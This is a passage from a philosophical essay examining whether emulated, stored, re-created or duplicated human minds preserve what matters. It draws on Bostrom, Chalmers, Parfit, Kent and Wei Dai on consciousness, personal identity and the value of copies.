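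Torres points out that people in these disputes can mean different things by "human". Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. Under these definitions, AI could replace every member of our species without causing human extinction. So two people can agree that human extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether a future without human-like experience would be terrible too.

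### Kinds of experience we can't have

Super-beneficiaries might just have more of what we already enjoy, but Bostrom has also argued that there may be good things we can't yet imagine. In *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, Bostrom (2013) defines a posthuman as someone with at least one posthuman capacity, and focuses on healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion. He argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for us.

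Bostrom considers three doubts about becoming posthuman: we might not survive the change as the same people, we might have to abandon people or projects we are committed to, and we might lose a way of life we value. None of these shows that a posthuman life would be bad for a being who had always been posthuman. If such lives would be very good, they could make up most of the value of the best future, even if no human had reason to become posthuman.

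Children can't really understand what romantic love feels like, and Bostrom suggests, according to Shores's (2009) summary of his essay, that there may be posthuman emotions we won't know until we feel them. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom says there is a serious possibility of something very precious outside the human sphere, which gives us a reason to go there and find out. The comparison with children makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how good the unknown emotions would be. Adults can compare childhood with what came later because they remember it, but no one has been able to compare human life with a posthuman one.

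Even someone who made the change might not judge it neutrally. Blackford argues in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement would alter the standards by which we later assess the decision to enhance. On a smaller scale, one participant in the dispute about AI successors says his younger self would have been horrified by the person he had become 15 years later, but he now fully endorses the changes. Posthumans' satisfaction would be some evidence that their lives were good, just as adults' satisfaction is, but we couldn't rule out that they had come to want what they had.

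Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* is about life in a "solved world", where technology can do almost everything that needs doing. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview about the book, he says that getting rid of everything bad might be reason enough to want such a world. He then lists good things it could contain, starting with pleasure, which he thinks may be the most important. People could also take pleasure in beauty or truth, and set themselves arbitrary goals, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball only with a club. Some purposes would be less artificial, such as writing a speech for a friend's wedding, which a machine couldn't do for you if she wants you to write it yourself.

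Bostrom also expects "quiet values" to matter more, such as honouring one's ancestors, keeping up traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape. We barely notice them now because urgent problems take up our attention. Some of these values depend on a connection with the past, so they give posthumans a reason to remember us and perhaps to continue some of our customs. But people can honour their ancestors without living as they did, and Bostrom says it would be a bit of a letdown if humans in their current form went on doing the same old things for millions of years.

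Bostrom admits that utopias become less attractive as we add improvements. A world like ours without childhood leukaemia is plainly better, but after enough such changes many people no longer want to live there. The changes may have destroyed something valuable. Bostrom suggests another possible explanation, which is that our goals depend on our present circumstances, so a very different life seems to belong to someone else. If he is right, our reluctance is weak evidence about how good that life would be.

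### Which parts of our lives would anyone keep?

Present-day lives contain illness, drudgery and grief as well as the love and laughter that defenders of human-like experience tend to mention. Torres notes that about 1.2 billion people live in acute poverty, 280 million have depression and 55 million have dementia, and that hunger and related illnesses kill 25,000 people every day. Torres gives these figures to explain one argument for pro-extinctionism, the view that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Torres has some sympathy with the argument but is not a pro-extinctionist.

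The figures are a reason not to preserve the full range of present-day lives, but they don't show that human life is bad on the whole. They count only harms, and many people with depression or little money are glad to be alive. Most of these harms also aren't essential to being human. Someone could have a recognisably human life without hunger or dementia, and a best feasible future would presumably have neither. The figures therefore don't settle whether better lives of the same general kind are worth having.

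Choosing which parts of human experience to keep is hard because removing a hardship can also remove something people value. A medieval peasant who worked all day might have imagined paradise as plenty to eat and time to rest. Many people now have both, and Bostrom notes that boredom and a lack of purpose can take the place of hunger. He compares the things we have to do to an insect's exoskeleton, which gives shape to the soft parts inside. Almost no one would choose to keep the drudgery of cleaning floors for a living, but someone who lost the job might also lose the sense that other people needed her.

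Suppose a woman went through an ordinary day and marked the parts she would want in an ideal life. She might keep dinner with her friends and an hour of playing the piano, and cross out the commute and the toothache. She would be choosing by how good each experience was, since all of them are equally human. If the same standard applies to experiences no human has had, some of those might be better than the dinner. To deny this, she would have to say that the standard makes sense only within a human life.

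Grief offers some support for that reply. It is painful, but a person who could never grieve might not be able to love the way we do, so we can't judge grief by how it feels. One participant in the dispute about AI successors expects us to want enhanced humans to keep some capacity for suffering, partly so that sad stories can still move them. But they could keep that capacity without the tragedies that now cause suffering. A widow might refuse a drug that would end her grief, because she thinks her husband's death ought to hurt, but she would not have wanted him to die so that she could grieve.

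## Does an uploaded, stored or re-created life preserve what matters?

Even if medicine stopped ageing, few people alive today would survive in their biological bodies for as long as a good future might last. If everyone faced the death rate of an American aged about 30, only about one person in 670 would still be alive after 5,000 years. The rest could last that long only by becoming emulations, or by leaving records from which someone could later run or rebuild them.

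Preserving the human kind of experience only requires emulations to be conscious in the way we are. Preserving the people who are alive today also requires each emulation to be the same person as the original, or to have some relation to the original that is just as good as being the same person.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes several ways to emulate a brain. In the method many people expect to come first, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In another, tiny robots attach to the neurons of a living brain, learn to do what each neuron does, and take over from the neurons one at a time.

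Both methods aim at a copy in which every part responds to its inputs as the original did. That is possible only if a computer can calculate what neurons do, which Chalmers assumes. Some philosophers think even a perfect copy would feel nothing, because experience requires living tissue. Functionalists think the right pattern of causes and effects is enough to produce experience. No one can explain how silicon could do this, but Chalmers points out that no one can explain how neurons do either.

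His argument for functionalism uses gradual replacement. Suppose that silicon parts take over from a man's neurons one by one. Each part does the same job as the neuron it replaces, so his behaviour never changes, and at the end he still says that he is conscious. Three things could have happened to his experience:

- It stopped suddenly. Replacing a single neuron then turned a rich experience into none. We can divide that step into smaller ones and ask the question again, until the loss of some minute part of a neuron switches off a whole mind.
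- It faded. Partway through, he was watching a basketball game in which the bright red shirts looked pale pink to him, yet he sincerely reported that they were bright red.
- It never changed.

Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe, so he concludes that a full emulation would be conscious. He thinks an extension of the argument shows that it would also have the same kind of experiences as the original. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect.

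Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, looks for a fourth possibility. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity in a brain. As silicon replaces neurons, at some stage it becomes unclear whether the man's head still contains a brain, just as it can be unclear whether someone with thinning hair is bald. It is then also unclear whether he has his original experience, but clear that he has no other. So he never definitely sees shirts as pink while calling them red, and replacing a single neuron never takes him from definitely conscious to definitely unconscious.

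Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries we can't discover. If they are right, one neuron does make the difference. Mogensen argues that even this would be less strange than it sounds. If someone writes a sentence about Kim's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter until nothing is left, but the sentence describes the socks as bright yellow for as long as it can be read. An experience might likewise keep its full content until its physical basis failed.

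This reply faces a problem if the surgeons start with all the neurons that handle vision. We would then expect the man to go blind without noticing, while still hearing the crowd. To avoid that result, Mogensen has to assume that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of a larger pattern that includes the rest. He calls this the greatest weakness of his response. But people with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage, insist that they can see, so anyone who relies on the argument needs to explain why the man's case would be harder to accept. Mogensen concludes only that we should be less confident that minds made of very different materials can be conscious.

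On the total view, emulations can be worth creating even if they are unlikely to be conscious. If the energy that supports one human life could support 120 times as much digital life, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, emulations offer more expected experience as long as the chance that they are conscious is above 1 in 120. But if a civilisation moved everyone into computers on that basis and emulations were not conscious, it would contain no experience at all. It might never discover the mistake, because its inhabitants would still say they felt fine. Chalmers expects people to stop doubting that emulations are conscious once they have friends with partly replaced brains who behave normally. By his own description, though, the friends would behave that way whether or not they were conscious.

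### Would it be the same person?

An emulation of a person might be conscious and still be someone else. Chalmers imagines having a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead, so being exactly like a person is not enough to be that person.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. On biological views, a person survives as long as their brain or body does, so a scan that destroys the brain kills them. On psychological views, a person survives as long as the right links of memory, character and intention continue, and an emulation could have those links. On further-fact views, identity involves something beyond both, such as having the same soul. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that included the question of whether someone would survive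 a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter.

| View of identity | Accept or lean towards it | Teleporter is survival | Teleporter is death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | – | 38% | 31% |

The survey did not ask about emulation, which is a harder case because the new brain isn't made of living cells. The biological view has not lost support since. In the 2020 survey, 19% of respondents supported it, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

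Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, suggests that a science of consciousness might reveal a further fact about personal identity, much as the discovery of DNA did about fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, people could reasonably have said that a child's father was simply the man who took on the role, but DNA gave them another fact to care about.

Chalmers gives arguments for and against the view that a person survives uploading. Suppose technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him, then run the emulation. The biological Dave keeps his possessions and his friends, and it seems natural to say that the digital one is not Dave. It is hard to see how destroying the original brain would make the digital one Dave. Now suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so he seems to survive them all. If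 he does, he should also survive when the same process takes an hour or a minute, and perhaps when it happens all at once. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person survives a scan that destroys the brain, though he would hesitate before trying it, and he is fairly confident that a person survives gradual replacement.

Someone unsure whether uploading preserves what matters could wait until she is dying. If the biological view is true, a healthy woman of 40 would lose the rest of her life to a scan that destroys her brain, but at most a few days if she had it done on her deathbed.

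### Parfit's case against caring about identity

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that we can decide whether to welcome such procedures without knowing whether the same person comes out. His main example is brain surgery. People have survived losing half of their brain, and it seems he would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into the body of an identical twin. So he should also survive if they moved one half and destroyed the other.

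Now suppose that he is one of triplets, and that surgeons successfully move each half of his brain into a different brother's body. Two people wake up, both with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people and he is one. Neither has a better claim to be him than the other, so Parfit thinks the best description is that he is neither. Yet his relation to each of them is exactly what it would have been if the other transplant had failed, in which case he would have survived. Parfit concludes that we "ought to regard division as being about as good as ordinary survival". Treating it as death would be like refusing a drug that doubles the years one has left, merely because the extra years run at the same time as the others.

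Parfit uses "R" for the relation that he has to both people, which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity, the two relations that Gustafsson and Kosonen distinguish. Identity is R plus uniqueness, meaning that only one future person has the relation. Uniqueness seems too trivial to matter much. Suppose a teleporter sends Parfit's blueprint to Mars, where his only duplicate wakes up. If scientists on a moon of Jupiter later build another from the same blueprint, the man on Mars stops being Parfit, though no one on Mars notices any change. Parfit thinks that what he had reason to care about can't depend on events so far away, so it must be R.

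Bernard Williams starts from the same example and draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that two duplicates couldn't both be the original, and each has the same relation to the original that a single duplicate would have, so a single duplicate isn't the original either. Williams prefers a physical account of identity. Parfit replies that brains can divide too, so physical accounts face a similar problem. David Lewis suggests that two people shared the body all along and the operation only separated them. If so, both survive, and identity can still be what matters. *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* objects that Parfit's conclusion doesn't follow from his account of persons and depends on an unstated, contentious claim about which material things exist.

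Parfit's *The unimportance of identity* gives a simpler example with only one person. All of a patient's brain cells have a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. They can either remove and replace a hundredth of the brain at a time, or remove all of it before inserting the replicas. The patient ends up with the same new cells either way. If identity requires the same brain, the first procedure saves his life and the second ends it, even though they differ only in the order of the steps. It is hard to believe that the order could matter so much. Someone who thinks an unbroken stream of consciousness is essential could still prefer the first procedure, but only if the patient stays awake for it.

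Parfit's view is harder to accept when the original lives on for a while. In one story, a scanner sends his blueprint to Mars without destroying him, but damages his heart, so that he will die in a few days while his duplicate lives for another 40 years. Parfit thinks this prospect is also about as good as ordinary survival. Velleman disagrees in *Persons in Prospect*. He thinks what matters is whether a later person can remember one's experiences from the inside, which requires memories derived from those experiences. The man on Mars can't remember anything the dying man experiences after the scan, so they lack the connection that matters, however similar they are.

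This dispute matters a great deal for anyone who gives priority to people who already exist. If Parfit is right, emulation could give everyone alive today an enormously long life, and perhaps several at once. If the biological view is right and identity matters, our emulations would not be us, however many there were. Their experiences might be entirely human, but on a strict person-affecting view they would not make the future better.

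### What is a mind worth while no one is running it?

On the total view, a stored mind that isn't running is worth only as much as the option to run it. If a record has one chance in a thousand of yielding 100 good years, its expected value is at most a tenth of a good year. It may be much less, because the same hardware could run another mind. The option has value only if the stored mind would do better than the best alternative, or if there is spare hardware.

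Those who think existing people have special claims can't treat a stored mind as one candidate among many. Chalmers compares reviving a frozen brain to waking someone from a long coma, though he notes that no one knows whether freezing keeps enough information. If the comparison holds, deleting a person's record takes away whatever chance they had of living again. It is less clear what they would lose if that chance were already zero.

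We may not need to know whether she exists while the record is stored. Parfit describes a watch of his that lay in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. Some would say that the watch existed throughout, others that it stopped existing and started again, but either way he got his watch back. Similarly, if running the record would continue her life, her future experiences will be just as good however we describe the gap.

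An old record is worth less to the person it records than a recent one. Suppose a woman makes a backup at 40 and dies at 80. Running it would bring back someone who has never met her grandchildren and knows nothing of the second half of her life. Even Parfit, as Velleman quotes him, grants that a duplicate who has lived separately for 40 years gives him something "not nearly as good as ordinary survival".

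An archive might also be good for its own sake because of its connection with the past, as Lincoln's pen may be. That would give a later civilisation a reason to look after it. But the archive would then be valuable as an object, and none of that value would lie in anyone's experience.

### Rebuilding people from records

Most people who die will leave no scan. Chalmers considers rebuilding them from their genes, medical images, videos, writings and what others remember of them. He thinks a superintelligent AI might reconstruct much of a person from these, because all human minds are alike in many respects and even limited information would rule out many possibilities.

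There is probably no exact level of accuracy at which a re-creation becomes the original person. People forget things and change their opinions without dying, and on Parfit's view there may be no answer to whether the person survives in intermediate cases. Small gaps in the records could still matter. If the records leave open 20 independent yes-or-no facts about a woman's mind, about a million different minds fit them equally well. A civilisation that picked one of these minds to build would almost certainly get something wrong. If it built them all, one would match her exactly, and the other million or so would be people who had never lived.

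Accuracy may not be enough, either. Velleman points out that a distorted photograph of the Empire State Building is still a photograph of it, and that a faulty memory can still be a memory of a real event if it derives from that event. By this standard, a rebuilt Einstein with patchy memories has a better claim to be Einstein than a perfect match produced by chance. Parfit allows the psychological links to have any cause, but a chance match has no causal link to the original person.

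It would also matter which records the builders used. Einstein's own letter about a walk comes from his experience of it, but a "memory" built from a friend's account would be the friend's view of Einstein, rewritten as if it were Einstein's own memory. If neither of them mentioned the weather, the builders would have to make it up.

Rebuilding people who have died benefits them if it continues their lives, because they get more good years. If it doesn't, the builders have made a new person with a dead person's memories, and on a strict person-affecting view no one is better off. Long before computers, people disputed whether someone brought back this way would be the same person. Parfit mentions Christians who insist on burial because they think that if their ashes were scattered, even God could make only a replica of them. Others believe that God could bring them back by reassembling the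 same matter.

Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to rebuild everyone who ever lived. He jokes that he writes about the subject in the hope that they will rebuild him to prove him wrong.

### Friendship and achievement in a simulation

Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, feeling as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we have reason not to plug in for life, because we want to write the novel and have the friend, not just to feel as if we do.

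If he is right, an emulation living alone in a simulated world could have all the feelings of a good life without its friendships or achievements. A hedonist would see no loss, but someone who thinks half the value of a life comes from real relationships and accomplishments would think half the value was gone.

Kent discusses human emulations on a computer that is completely cut off from the rest of the world. Its builders run it only because they think human life is good in itself. One person alone would be miserable, so they add an environment that seems to be full of other people. To the objection that a life based on this deception has no value, Kent replies that the builders could emulate a large community instead, over many generations if need be.

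This seems to restore most of what the machine left out. If emulations are conscious, a woman's friends really care about her, and a doctor who cures a patient relieves real pain. Some achievements would still be illusory. An astronomer who thought she had found a new galaxy would have found a feature of a computer program. But an emulation could know what she was and talk to people outside, and she would then be no more deluded than someone who had moved abroad.

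Keeping one woman's friendships in this way means running her friends as well, and their friends. If that takes a community of 10,000, keeping her takes 10,000 times the resources, but the resources per life are the same, and the others have lives worth living too. Rebuilding the community from incomplete records is a bigger difficulty. The builders might know a great deal about her but have only a few photographs of her husband. They could give her a conscious and loving husband, but he would be largely their invention, and the marriage would not be the one she had.

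### Experiences that have already happened

If the value of an outcome depends on everything that ever happens in it, a wedding in 2026 adds just as much value whether or not anyone remembers it a million years later. Some people may want to re-create the past because they fear that it will otherwise be lost, but on this view the past keeps its value even if no one re-creates it.

An exact re-run of the day would add a second instance of the same experience. If the second instance is worth as much as the first, which many people doubt, the total value rises from 10 to 20. If it is worth nothing, the total stays at 10. The first wedding keeps its value with or without the re-run.

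If value adds up, past experiences also make no difference to the comparison between futures, however good they were. Every future still open to us, including the one in which humanity dies out tomorrow, has the same past, so the past adds the same value at every point on the scale from extinction to a best feasible future. People now alive can add to the value of the future through the years they have left, and a later civilisation can add new experiences like theirs.

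Re-running a past life wouldn't give the repeated years to anyone who had died. The re-run starts from an earlier point and stops where the original stopped, so no one in it carries on from the end of the first life. A widow who wants her wedding day back might be glad to hear that a future civilisation will re-run it, but she won't be there, and the bride won't know that the day has happened before.

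## Is a second copy of the same experience worth as much as the first?

Here, "present-day human experience" means the particular experiences of people alive now, which a later civilisation could run once, a billion times or never. Re-running the widow's wedding day would not benefit her, but it might make the world better by adding another happy day. However, an exact re-run might not produce a second experience at all, and even if it did, the second might be worth less than the first.

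### One experience or two?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains that match atom for atom and go through exactly the same conscious states. Duplication is the claim that there are two experiences, exactly alike, while Unification is the claim that both brains produce a single experience. Both sides agree that there is one type of experience but disagree about how many tokens of it there are. The number of people is a separate question, since perhaps two people could share an experience, or one person could have two at once.

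Bostrom takes the question seriously because someone might consider copying a brain that is in severe pain. If Duplication is true, the copy adds another experience of agony to the world, which is a strong reason not to make it, whereas if Unification is true, it adds no pain. Nobody could decide whether to go ahead by choosing a definition, so the dispute is about more than words. Bostrom thinks it farfetched that torturing someone could be less bad because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

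Unification is even harder to accept if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thought likely on the evidence of the time. If space is infinite and chance processes have some probability of producing any given human brain state, then every such state occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that every possible human experience already exists exactly once. Nobody could add happiness or pain to the world, so a surgeon who operated without anaesthetic would add no pain.

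A defender of Unification can reply that an infinite universe is a problem for Duplication too. If infinitely many agonies of exactly this kind already exist, one more does not make the total any worse. Someone who accepts Duplication must therefore judge the surgeon by something other than the total, such as the difference he makes locally. But under Duplication we can at least say that he caused an agony that would not otherwise have occurred.

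Bostrom also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from evidence. Suppose the background radiation left over from the early universe is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some observers will measure 3.1 degrees because of a fault or illusion. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if Unification is true, each possible experience of reading a thermometer exists exactly once, and there are presumably as many possible experiences of a wrong reading as of a right one. Someone who accepts Unification would need another account of why measurements are evidence.

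Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons swap small matching parts until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you never seem to cross the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences throughout, one for each brain, whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter.

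### How there could be 0.85 of a mind

If copying a mind creates a second experience, it must do so at some stage of the copying. To find that stage, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and describes how to turn one such computer into two. He begins with a single wire:

1. An electrical signal passes along the wire.
2. We imagine a plane that divides the wire lengthwise. No current happens to cross it.
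3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the wire where the plane was.
4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart.

If we do this to every part of the computer, we end up with two computers running the same program. Step 2 is only imagined, and step 4 only moves things that already work separately, so the second experience must appear at step 3. Before step 3, if something blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would flow through the lower half instead. After it, each half would keep working whatever happened to the other. The number of experiences therefore depends on what the parts *would* do if something disturbed them, even if nothing ever does.

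Insulation can be added gradually, for example by finishing one component before starting on the next. At first this duplicates only single logic gates, whose outputs rejoin immediately, and a single gate is far too simple to support an experience. As the separate stretches of circuit grow, they become large enough to support fragments of experience, each duplicated in full, and eventually the whole experience.

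The other way is to put very thin insulation everywhere and slowly thicken it. Bostrom treats thin insulation as a device that lets a signal across with probability P, so there is one computer when P is 1 and two when P is 0. At values in between, signals will usually cross, but in a very rare run the insulation might block every one. The two halves would then behave exactly like separate computers, but only by luck. It is not obvious that luck is enough to make them two computers, because running a program seems to require some reliability, and reliability comes in degrees.

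A single computer with unreliable parts raises the same difficulty. An AND gate should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Suppose that each gate gives the right answer 99% of the time. A program with 1,000 such steps would run without error about once in 23,000 attempts, and a mind would need vastly more steps than that. But suppose that a lucky run does occur. Bostrom distinguishes three cases:

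- Each gate is reliable, but a separate device can disable it. On this run the device never does, so the program really ran.
- The device disables some of the gates, which then give the right outputs by accident. The computer only mimicked the program.
- The gates have nothing but a 99% tendency to give the right output. It is unclear whether the program ran.

In the third case, the gates gradually become less reliable, going from complete reliability to pure chance. There is certainly an experience at the start and none at the end, and any point chosen for it to vanish suddenly would be arbitrary. It can't vanish piece by piece either, since every part of the experience relies on equally unreliable gates. Bostrom concludes that the *amount* of experience falls smoothly while its character stays the same. A computer might produce 0.85 of a mind, and two partly separated computers might produce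 1.78.

It is hard to see what it would mean for the amount of pain to fall from one unit to 0.3 while the pain feels exactly the same. Bostrom answers that there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people do. That makes fractions no more mysterious than Duplication, though it won't persuade someone who already doubts that a second copy makes any difference. One could instead say that in the intermediate cases there is no fact about whether the program ran. Bostrom thinks fractions could still be a useful way to sharpen our rough idea of a mind.

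If experience can come in fractional amounts, Chalmers's critics have another way to resist his argument about replacing neurons with silicon. The man at the basketball game in his thought experiment could go on seeing bright red shirts while the amount of his experience dropped to nothing. He would notice no change, because the quality of his experience would stay the same. If that is possible, an emulation could behave perfectly and contain very little experience. A hundred good years on hardware that produced 0.85 of a mind would be worth as much as 85 good years of a whole one.

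### Thick wires and split circuits

Bostrom's account of when one mind becomes two has a strange consequence. Suppose a happy mind runs on a computer two atoms thick. Sliding insulation between the two layers of atoms would create a second happy mind and so double the happiness, even though each layer would keep doing exactly what it did before and the mind would notice nothing.

*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a forum post, gives some more everyday examples. In principle, rows of dominoes could run any computer program, as could a person with a pencil and enough paper. If the dominoes were running a mind, it is unclear whether cutting each one in half would make a second mind. The same goes for writing every pencil mark twice, or just using a thicker pencil. The post uses the name Ignore-Copies for the view that the number of copies of an experience can't matter,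 because there is no definite answer to how many exist.

UDASSA, a theory of how much weight to give different possible experiences when reasoning about one's place in the universe, implies another answer. According to the *UDASSA* page of Issa Rice's wiki, Wei Dai first proposed it and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. An experience gets more weight if short descriptions are enough to locate it. Each layer of the thick computer provides a separate way to locate the same experience, so the computer counts double even before anyone splits it. The table compares the three answers, counting the thin computer as one unit.

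| View | Thin computer | Thick computer | Thick computer split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of copies doesn't matter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent circuits count separately | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Thickness counts | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each row has an implication that is hard to accept. On the first, we may copy a mind in agony as often as we like. On the third, someone running on a thick computer might have as much reason to fear a move to a thinner one as a 50% chance of death. The second makes insulation morally important, but its defenders can reply that any two minds count as two because they can diverge. Once the circuits are separate, someone could hurt one mind without hurting the other. However, the value of an experience seems to depend on what actually happens, not on what could happen.

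### Alice a billion times, or a billion people

Someone can accept that every run of a life produces its own experience and still doubt that the repeats are worth much. Kent tests this doubt with an example in which a group of 21-year-olds, including Alice and Bob, are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. There is just enough time to scan them. Their lives can then continue as emulations on computers cut off from the rest of the world, and all would be equally good. We can run Alice's life N times or run N different people once each, either side by side or one after another.

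The copies of Alice are exact. The programs generate no randomness of their own, and if Alice tosses a coin or performs a quantum experiment, every run takes the result from the same prepared list of random numbers. No run has any memory or knowledge of the others.

Kent finds no good reason to care whether the lives happen at the same time or one after another, as long as no catastrophe interrupts the series. In relativity, the difference can depend only on whether a light signal from one life could just reach the other, which hardly seems to affect what either life is worth.

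The choice between running Alice N times and running N different people is harder. If each life has value V and values add up, both options are worth NV. But running Alice N times would probably take fewer resources, since she needs to be scanned only once and her emulation needs to be optimised for speed or energy use only once. On this view, it is therefore probably better to run Alice N times. Two intuitions conflict with this conclusion. Replication futility is the claim that running Alice N times is worth no more than running her once. Replication inferiority is the weaker claim that running her N times is worth less than running N different people.

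Unification, the view that identical runs produce a single experience, would explain why repeats are futile. But someone could believe that each run is a distinct experience and still think that repeating Alice's life adds nothing once the universe contains it. Kent can't escape the thought that it would be less good to create a universe with a billion identical Alices than one with a billion different people. He would be glad of an extra year of life as an emulation, but not especially grateful to hear that computers elsewhere would run the same year again. Parfit may have felt something similar, since he thought division was about as good as ordinary survival even though it doubles the years a person has left.

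Kent acknowledges that the usual reason for thinking extra goods are worth less doesn't apply here. An eleventh orange gives us less pleasure because we have already eaten ten. But nobody outside the computers ever meets Alice, so no one can tire of her, and each run is the only life she knows. Ten copies of one painting would make a museum dull for its visitors, but Alice's happiness is worth having even if nobody else sees it.

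Kent suggests that the intuition may come from a sense of justice, because it seems unfair to give Alice N lives and Bob none. We can remove this factor by supposing that only Alice's scan survived, so the choice is between running her once and running her a billion times. Bob gets nothing either way, so anyone who still thinks the extra runs are nearly worthless can't be relying on fairness.

### Copies that differ by a pixel

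Real emulations might not be perfect copies. Suppose that once or twice in each run, one point in Alice's field of vision is briefly the wrong shade, with no further effects. Kent argues that Alice's life would be worth almost exactly as much with such a glitch as without one, so a billion slightly different runs should be worth almost exactly as much as a billion identical ones. If identical repeats add nothing, near-identical ones would add almost nothing. He thinks this also holds if a small difference lasts a lifetime, such as seeing every red in a slightly different shade.

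Kent's principle can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone might be sure that two women whose lives differ only in how they see red have two full lives, each worth living for its own sake. If so small a difference can't change the total value much, then two identical lives must also be worth nearly twice as much as one. The principle implies that the two pairs of lives have nearly the same total value, but we still have to decide which pair's value we are surer about.

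Tiny differences cause particular trouble for people who think repeats are futile because Unification is true. On Unification, two identical Alices share a single stream of experience. If one of them hears a faint hum all her life, there are two streams, and the amount of experience has doubled. To deny that the value has also nearly doubled, a defender of Unification has to say that value depends on how *different* experiences are.

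Kent imagines telling an artificial intelligence to produce as many human lives as possible in the part of the universe we can reach. It would find the human life that is easiest to run and run it everywhere. If we then told it that identical lives don't count separately, it would fill the universe with trivial variations of that life. To prevent this, we would need to give it a distance d(L, L′) that measures how different any two lives are, and a rule that uses these distances to value any collection of lives.

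Kent doesn't have such a rule, and it is hard to see how to start writing one. How similar two lives are depends on whether we compare events or feelings. Two nurses might have the same routine and opposite temperaments, while a nurse and a sailor might feel much the same from day to day. The rule also can't treat near-copies of near-copies as one life. We could change Alice's life in tiny steps until it became Bob's, with each version almost identical to the next, and the rule would then count their two quite different lives as one.

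On a distance measure like this, some people alive today might also be so alike that together they count for less than the same number of more varied people. Kent thinks we can reasonably treat any two existing human lives as infinitely far apart for practical purposes, and warns that other measures could become coded attempts to dehumanise disliked groups. It is less clear how to treat two worker ants from the same nest, or two sheep in the same field.

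If human lives can differ only so much, a large enough population must contain near-copies. Suppose only 100 yes-or-no features determine how different one life is from another. There would then be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ kinds of life. A supercluster running 10³⁸ human minds at a time, as on Bostrom's estimate, would contain about 80 million lives of each kind on average. With 1,000 such features, there would be about 10³⁰¹ kinds, and the supercluster would not need to contain any repeats. So the value of a universe full of humans could depend heavily on how finely we distinguish between lives.

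Discounting similar lives might help with Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which is that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy ones. Kent suggests that lives barely worth living might all be drab in much the same way, so even a great many of them might have little total value. But the discount also strengthens the case for giving resources to Nozick's utility monster, because the monster is unique and human beings resemble one another.

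### A hundred copies of the world

In Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an all-knowing being called Omega tells you that you and everyone else live in a simulation. A hundred identical copies of it are running independently, but the organisation that maintains them has almost run out of money. It has two options and was going to pick one at random, but Omega has stepped in to let you choose instead:

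- (A) One copy runs until the end of the universe, and the other 99 shut down now.
- (B) The organisation makes a bet that has a 1% chance of saving all 100 copies and a 99% chance of losing them all.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in either case, so the options are equally good if every copy counts fully and values add up. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too. He thinks extra copies of him add little value, so destroying some of them loses little as long as one survives.

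One reader of the post explains the preference as ordinary risk aversion. Another replies that people are risk-averse with money because their first $100 helps them more than their last. Being risk-averse about copies for the same reason would mean valuing the first copy more than the hundredth, which is what needs explaining.

We can also change the example so that the organisation runs 100 *different* civilisations, each as good as ours. Many people might still prefer to save one for certain, to avoid the risk of losing everything. To the extent that they would, the preference for A in Dai's example doesn't depend on the simulations being identical.

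Another reader supposes that someone richer is running 50 further copies of the simulation, which are sure to continue. If all that matters is that some copy survives, then choosing A, choosing B, and telling the organisation to shut down all 100 copies and spend the money on a good time are equally good. The reader can accept being indifferent between A and B but still thinks both are better than shutting everything down, which makes sense only if extra copies have some value. Dai also grants that his intuition has limits, since few people facing death would take much comfort in the possibility that exact copies of them exist in other possible worlds.

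### Copies and quantum physics

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on a separate branch of the universe. Suppose standard quantum theory gives result 0 of a measurement a probability of 2/3 and result 1 a probability of 1/3. If both results are certain to occur, it is puzzling what these probabilities mean and why they aren't both 1/2. The numbers come from the Born rule, which sets the probability of a result equal to the square of a quantity called its amplitude.

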